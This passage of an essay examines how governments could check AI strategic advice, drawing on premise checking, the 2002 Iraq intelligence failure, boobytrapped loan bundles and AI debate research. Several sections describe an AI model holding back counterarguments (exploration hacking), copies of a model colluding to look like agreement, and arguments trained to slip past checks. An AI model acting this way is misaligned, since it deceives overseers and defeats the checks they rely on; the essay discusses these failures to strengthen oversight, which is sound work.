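Several premises may also share a source. Suppose three newspapers report that the neighbour's cabinet is divided, and the staff confirm that all three printed the story. If each report had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.8%. But if all three reporters had relied on the same former minister, that chance would be 20%.

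Omissions are the hardest to catch. The system may have left out, for example, that the neighbour holds an election in December and that looking weak would hurt every candidate. The premise that nothing important is missing would then be false, and the recommendation could fail even if the other 39 premises were true. The staff can't discover the omission by studying those 39. Random sampling doesn't help either, because there is no list of omissions to sample from.

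Sometimes the system will know about the omitted consideration. Barnes and Christiano describe a goal for debate that would cover this case. If a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it should also tell people about them. Their rule against misleading sets of true claims serves the same purpose, but only if the debater knows what is misleading.

Dividing the premises among many people makes these flaws even harder to see. If one official checks the budget gap and another checks the downgrade, neither is likely to ask whether the two are the same piece of evidence. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their assessments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

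### Judgments built on judgments

US intelligence agencies made a mistake of this kind before the Iraq war. Their joint estimate of October 2002 concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, investigators found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical stockpiles and no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) listed "layering" as one of several reasons for the failure. Analysts had built new assessments on earlier ones without carrying forward the doubts about the earlier ones.

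In the committee's example, analysts treated the presence of a certain tanker truck as a possible sign of activity related to chemical or biological weapons. Largely on that basis, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgment was the main basis for the October estimate's conclusion that Iraq was making chemical weapons again and might have stockpiled as much as 500 metric tons of chemical agent.

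The committee did not assign probabilities to these three steps, but if each had a 70% chance of being right, given that the one before it was right, the chance that all three were right would be 34%. An aide who checked only the final step would have found a correctly quoted official assessment that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons, with only the word "might" to indicate the doubt about the truck.

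The committee considered building on earlier judgments legitimate and often useful, provided that analysts also passed on the accumulated uncertainty. Its criticism was narrower than that of the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*, a July 2004 news story that called layering "a flawed methodology".

The same estimate also shows how much can depend on a shared source. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came mostly from one informant, who turned out to have made the story up. US agencies had no direct access to the informant and little time to notice the problem. They began work by 12 September, approved the estimate on 1 October, and skipped the usual outside expert review because of the schedule.

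Layering differs from an obfuscated argument in that an investigator could find the flaw by following the chain back to the truck. The committee's staff eventually did so after working through more than 20,000 pages, but the people who relied on the estimate didn't have the time or the access to do the same.

### Bad loans in well-mixed bundles

Sometimes nobody can feasibly find a flaw in how the parts fit together, even if they have every document. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) prove this for a simple model of the products banks make by bundling loans. The proof assumes an unproven but widely believed conjecture.

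In the model, a bank holds loans of many classes, such as loans to borrowers in one state with similar credit scores. In most classes, each loan has a 50% chance of default. A few classes are "lemons", in which every loan will default. The bank knows which classes these are, but the buyers don't. The bank divides the loans among many products, each of which pays a fixed sum unless too many of its loans default.

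Suppose a product contains 100 loans and pays out unless more than 65 of them default. If all 100 are ordinary, about 50 will default, and the chance that the product fails to pay is about 0.1%. If 30 are lemons, which are certain to default, about 35 of the other 70 will default too, and the chance that the product fails to pay rises to about 45%.

If a bank distributes its loans among its products at random, the bad loans are spread thinly and do little damage. A dishonest bank can concentrate them in some of its products, which Arora and colleagues call a boobytrap. It can do this while publishing the full and accurate contents of every product, and each product still has a varied mix of loans. The only sign of cheating is that a certain group of loan classes appears together in a certain group of products more often than chance would explain.

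A buyer with unlimited computing power would find this pattern by checking every possible group of classes. There are more than 10^71 ways to choose 40 classes from 1,000. Much faster methods can find a crude boobytrap, but the conjecture implies that in a large enough market, the bank can plant one that no fast method can detect. Buyers can then lose more than the lemons were worth, because a lemon that pushes a product over its limit also wipes out what the good loans would have paid.

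In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove the cheating even after seeing which loans defaulted. An honest bank also has no simple way to prove that its products are free of boobytraps. Arora and colleagues found ways to design tamper-proof products, but only for their simple setting.

Arora and colleagues wrote about finance, so any lesson for AI advice is again an inference. Their result shows that people can have complete and accurate information about every part of something and still be unable to tell whether someone has arranged the parts dishonestly. This is a bigger problem for a recommendation based on thousands of documents than for one with 40 premises. Forty premises form only 780 pairs, and a diligent team could check each pair for double counting. The team would get stuck because it lacks knowledge about the neighbour, which faster computers wouldn't provide. The proof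 also requires a bank that knows which loans are bad, whereas the author of an obfuscated argument doesn't know where the flaw is.

### Do strategic arguments work like chains?

The 63% figure assumes that a single false premise would invalidate the recommendation. An experienced analyst might object that strategic arguments involve weighing evidence, and that a good case can usually hold up without one or two of its points.

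This objection is strong. If the gas recommendation would still be right with any one of the 15 unchecked premises false, its chance of holding rises from 63% to 93%. If it would still be right with any two false, the chance is 99%, and at least 85% even if the premises aren't independent. Debate researchers would call this a more stable argument.

But some premises have to be true, however strong the other evidence is. If the stored gas runs out before the neighbour gives in, the government will have to pay in January, from a weaker position than in October. Many strategic cases probably combine evidence that can tolerate some errors with a few conditions that have to hold. If three such conditions are independent and each is 97% likely to hold, the whole case is at most about 91% likely to hold. Nobody appears to have measured how common such conditions are in real recommendations.

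The objection also assumes that somebody has weighed the evidence correctly, and checking the premises doesn't test that. Suppose the system scores each option out of ten. Holding out gets 6 for independence and 3 for keeping homes warm, while paying gets 2 and 8. Holding out wins by 4.8 to 4.4 if independence has 60% of the weight, but paying wins by 5 to 4.5 if the two aims have equal weight. The staff could confirm every fact behind the scores and still have no reason to choose 60% over 50%.

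Those weights are at least visible. Most recommendations summarize the weighing in a phrase such as "on balance", so the reader can't see how close the result was or how many premises could be false without changing it. If the system says that its recommendation would hold even if any two premises were false, the staff have to check that claim too.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems do this weighing inconsistently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which models made different decisions in a simulated crisis when researchers reworded the prompt or ran it again. It also cites a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. If a model gives different advice on the same facts, the facts can't have determined the advice, and confirming them wouldn't show which answer was better.

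### Human advisors

Leaders had all of these problems long before chatbots. Experienced analysts wrote the 2002 estimate on Iraq, for example. An article in Lawfare imagines John F. Kennedy consulting a purpose-built AI model as well as his human advisers during the Cuban missile crisis, but Kennedy couldn't have checked every premise of the humans' advice either. Bryson similarly argues that people can check the sources a person or a chatbot mentions, as long as somebody sets aside the resources to do it.

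An AI system can give staff much more material to check than a human adviser can. If an adviser needs a week to write a 40-premise case, that time gives the staff some idea of how long checking it should take. An AI system can write the same case in minutes, and another with 4,000 premises soon after, but the staff still check premises at the same speed.

Other people can also consult the same AI system. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a theoretical paper about professional advisors whose clients also use chatbots, notes that a human expert's advice may depend on private information or individual judgment. In contrast, anyone can often predict or reproduce a widely available AI system's output by asking it. This helps the staff, who can ask the system the same question ten times to see whether its advice changes, which would be difficult to do with a foreign minister.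 But the neighbour's government could also ask the system how long its customer is likely to hold out. A private model with secret data would be harder to predict.

A model's developer could also influence its advice. After the reports about Grok, House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked the White House to preserve the questions Trump and his staff had asked chatbots, along with the answers. InternetUA reports that they worried about errors and about manipulation by outsiders, including the companies that build the systems. Human advisers can have hidden loyalties too, but one company's model may advise several departments at once.

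An AI system could, however, build up a much longer record than any human adviser. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a system with a strong record in forecasting, and on hard questions whose answers people can later verify, might earn trust on questions that are harder to verify. In the gas example, such a record would be real evidence that the six forecasts are sound, but weaker evidence that the two weights are right or that the system has left nothing out.

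The greatest loss might be independent disagreement. The World Economic Forum article warns that organisations using the same models may share the same blind spots. In 2002, US agencies could use footnotes to dissent from parts of the Iraq estimate. The Air Force used one to dispute the claim that Iraq's small drones were probably meant to deliver biological weapons. It considered other uses more likely, and the Senate committee later found that the footnote matched the evidence better than the estimate did. If every agency had relied on the same AI model for its analysis, the Air Force might not have written that footnote.

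## Which strategic arguments premise checks can support

A few checks can justify trust in a recommendation that would be wrong only if many of its premises were false. An AI system can sometimes build its argument this way. In the gas example, the forecast that the neighbour will reopen talks within 60 days could rest on a series of claims that must all be true. The government could instead ask the system for nine separate signs that talks will reopen by then, and agree to accept the forecast if at least five are present.

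One sign might be that the neighbour depends on gas sales for a third of its budget. Another might be that its storage sites are nearly full, so it will soon have to shut down wells. As in the debate procedure of Li and colleagues, everyone has to agree on the rule before the system makes its case, because otherwise the system could pick whichever rule suits its evidence.

### Nine lines of support

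Suppose each of these nine lines of support rests on three premises, 27 in total, and the system claims that all nine lines hold. If fewer than five hold, at least five are false. Staff who pick three lines at random and check all nine of their premises will then find a false line 95% of the time. If the argument instead needed all 27 premises to hold and only one was false, nine random checks would find it only a third of the time.

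The staff have to pick the lines at random, because the system would offer its best ones. Zhang and colleagues count a passed check as evidence only if it had a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI system answered. A random draw provides that chance, unlike a question that only asks the system to clarify something.

Checking can also lead staff to reject sound advice, because each check is another chance to make a mistake. If they wrongly fail a sound premise one time in fifty, sound advice passes all nine checks only 83% of the time. Staff should therefore look more closely at a failed premise before rejecting the advice.

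The vote can't include conditions that have to hold whatever the nine signs show, such as having enough stored gas for 60 days. Staff have to check every one of these conditions.

Someone also has to confirm that five signs out of nine are enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that scientists test a conclusion drawn from many studies by leaving out each study in turn and seeing how much the result changes. Staff could remove lines from the case and ask a separate team whether it would still make the same forecast. They would need to remove four lines at a time rather than one, since the rule allows any four to fail. There are 126 ways to choose four out of nine, so the team would try a sample.

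### When refusing advice is dangerous

A government that accepts only sturdy advice of this kind will reject some correct advice. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* accepts the same drawback.

Rejecting the system's advice does little harm when there is a safe default. In October, the government could pay the higher price for one month while the system looks for a better argument. By January, with five days of gas left and a cold spell coming, there may be no safe default. The government must then either pay or hold out, and if it ignores the advice, it has to choose on some other basis.

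Suppose the argument for paying is a chain of premises with a 63% chance of being sound. Paying then has at least a 63% chance of being the right choice, since a recommendation can be right even if the argument for it is unsound. If the leader's own judgement is no better than a coin toss, refusing the advice lowers the chance of a good decision to 50%.

This comparison assumes the 63% is accurate. The true figure could be much lower if training has favoured false arguments that pass the checks. A leader in this position needs to know how often the system's fragile arguments have turned out to be right.

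The safety case sketch avoids the dilemma because it covers only low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions do little damage and developers keep retraining the system. It also excludes questions that involve value judgements. The gas crisis meets neither condition. A government can still ask for advice early, while refusing it would do little harm, and pay for reserves that keep a safe default available for longer.

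### Evidence from separate sources

Even if all nine signs are present, they may be weaker evidence than they seem. Nine independent signs, each as strong as the budget gap in the earlier example, would raise even odds to almost 20,000 to 1. If all nine are effects of that gap, the odds rise only to 3 to 1.

Independent evidence is valuable because separate errors rarely coincide. In a 1956 paper, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts by duplicating the parts and taking a majority vote. If nine parts each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, a majority fail at the same time less than once in a thousand trials.

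The first version of the prover-estimator paper, from 2025, used this idea to show that stable arguments exist. Its theorem covered arguments in which every human judgement has enough pieces of supporting evidence, each very likely to be right whatever the other pieces show. Replacing each judgement with a majority vote over its evidence then makes the argument stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left this theorem out of the corrected version of July 2026.

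The corrected definition of stability suggests why, because it allows for the worst possible correlation between doubts. An argument with 15 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 15. Backing each step with a majority vote among nine pieces of evidence, which has a ρ of 1.8, would raise the total to 27. Von Neumann's method still works for independent evidence, but it no longer makes a fragile argument stable in the sense the protocol requires.

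The first version also contained a warning that applies to the gas case. If people replace single judgements with majority votes and the evidence isn't independent, the votes can be wrong and lead them to accept a false conclusion. Asking the judge more questions about each piece of evidence can't settle whether the pieces are independent. That depends on how the evidence came about, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had no general method for finding out.

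It is especially hard to tell how pieces of evidence are linked when one model has gathered them all. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expect results from AI systems that do safety research to be more closely linked than results from human researchers, because the systems share weights and training data. If the people combining the evidence misjudge these links, their overall assessment could be badly wrong even if no single piece of evidence is.

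The same reasoning should apply to strategic advice. If a model misunderstands the neighbour's ruling party, that mistake may have shaped how it interpreted the budget, the press and the earlier disputes. For each pair of lines, staff can ask what single mistake would undermine both. Nine lines make only 36 pairs, so staff can check them all, but they won't notice a mistake they share with the model.

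Separate teams could also gather the lines from separate sources without seeing each other's work. This is slower and costs several times as much. Using several AI models is cheaper, but it helps less if they were all trained on the same newspapers' coverage of the neighbour.

### What a second AI system has to know

A second AI system could look for the mistakes that staff miss, but the guarantee for prover-estimator debate applies only if that system has roughly the same knowledge as the one that wrote the argument. A copy of the same model comes close to meeting this condition if it has the same documents and access to the first system's reasoning.

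A different model may not come close to knowing what the adviser knows. If the adviser has read intercepted messages from the neighbour's finance ministry and the critic has read only newspapers, the critic can't tell whether the adviser left out messages that count against its conclusion.

However, a copy shares the author's errors as well as its knowledge. If the model overestimates how much governments fear the bond markets, its copy will probably do the same and accept the argument. A model from another developer is more likely to object. A government would therefore want to use a copy to look for omissions and a different model to check the assumptions that the author and its copy share. The different model would also need access to the secret files, which is a security risk.

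Both critics have to try their best. A model might avoid a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it, a problem called exploration hacking. If two copies of a model held back in the same way, their debate would be short and look like agreement. The safety case sketch requires evidence that models aren't holding back, but offers only early ideas for obtaining it.

### When the human judges are wrong

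The officials who settle disputes may be biased towards the system's answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to judge GPT-4's answers to questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The participants checked each answer by doing online research, and became more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Half of them also received research questions written by GPT-4 to guide their checking, but these brought no overall benefit.

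GPT-4 is an old model, but a better one could make this bias worse by giving people more reason to expect it to be right. Staff who know what the system recommends are in the same position as the freelancers. Recchia and colleagues note that a judge would ideally not know which side the model favours. Officials could therefore judge each premise separately before they see the recommendation, with some opposite claims mixed in. This takes little effort, but it works only for premises that make sense on their own.

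UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a debate rule that allows for human errors in unknown places. The critic may overrule the judge on a small share of questions, say 1%, and the author wins only if the argument still holds with those rulings replaced. A saved copy of the critic decides which rulings to replace, and the organisers test it on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't replace too many. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the author can win exactly when some argument tolerates that share of errors.

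The weak point is the 1% error rate. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they ordinarily face, but the debaters choose which questions come up. At that rate, people would be wrong about 1,000 of every 100,000 ordinary questions, and a debater could draw all 27 premises of a recommendation from those 1,000. The error rate is also hard to measure when nobody knows the right answers. A partial remedy is to have larger, more expert teams spend more time on a sample of the questions and see how often they disagree with the original rulings.

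### Testing critics with planted errors

A critic's failure to find a flaw is reassuring only if the critic would probably have found one if there were one. Suppose staff think an argument has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, and the critic never objects to a sound argument. If the critic finds no flaw, that chance falls to 9% if the critic detects 90% of flaws, but only to 44% if it detects 20%.

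Staff can estimate the detection rate by planting errors in comparable arguments. They could collect 60 old recommendations that have held up and plant one error in each of 30, such as a changed figure, evidence counted twice or a missing consideration that mattered. The critic then reads all 60 without knowing which contain errors. If it finds all 30 errors, staff can be 95% confident that it detects at least nine out of ten errors of that kind. The other 30 cases show how often it raises false alarms. Preparing so many long cases could take experts months.

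Real errors may be much harder to find than planted ones. A deliberately changed figure often contradicts other figures in the document, but a real mistake may be consistent with the rest because the author reasoned from the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues add that training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think of planting. In an example from the same paper, an AI acting as a researcher tests whether another model is scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the name of the test file, where the model can read it.

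The adviser can also make the test results irrelevant by revising a draft until the critic stops objecting, because the critic has already missed any flaw that remains. Staff could reserve another critic that the adviser has never worked with and use it once, on the final draft. They could also plant mistakes from the system's earlier work that were discovered only later. These mistakes are more realistic, but there won't be many of them, and they exclude the mistakes that nobody ever found.

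Zhang and colleagues ran something close to a planted-error test with language models. They told one model to defend wrong answers to difficult exam questions, and a second model rejected most of these defences. In ordinary runs, the answers that the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. A critic that does well against deliberately false arguments may therefore be much less useful for catching unintentional mistakes.

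### Trusting judgement without an argument

Some good advice will fail all of these tests because nobody can make a case for it that is short or robust enough to check. Barnes and Christiano assumed that there are broadly two ways to know something: reasoning step by step and learning patterns from data. Debate is suited to the first. A model trained on every recorded gas dispute might be good at predicting how they end without being able to fully explain its predictions, as an experienced diplomat might be. For decisions that depend on such knowledge, the alternative they named was to trust what the model has learned instead of verifying each case.

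That trust would need a record of success, and a model's record on crises would be short. As with the planted errors, it would take about thirty correct calls in a row to show that a model is right nine times out of ten, and few governments face thirty comparable crises in a generation. The government could build a record faster from forecasts of smaller events, such as whether a foreign ministry will miss a debt payment, by recording them in advance and scoring them afterwards.

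It would then have to show that skill at small forecasts carries over to large decisions. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty in training AI systems for research that people can't reliably judge. Developers can train a model on easier tasks, but they can't score it on the hard ones, so they have to predict how it will do. In most fields, people discover earlier mistakes from later results, but that helps little if the first serious mistake causes a disaster.

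Barnes and Christiano also considered an approach called learning the prior, which would put some of the model's learned knowledge into a form people can examine. Developers would search for a written account of how the world works, such as how governments behave in gas disputes. People would have to find the account plausible in advance and predict past disputes well with it. They would then apply it to the new dispute themselves.

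For hard questions, the account could be far too long for anyone to read. People would need help from AI systems to judge and apply it, perhaps through debate, and false steps could go unnoticed there too. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought machine learning experiments or theory would be a better way to investigate this approach than more experiments with people.
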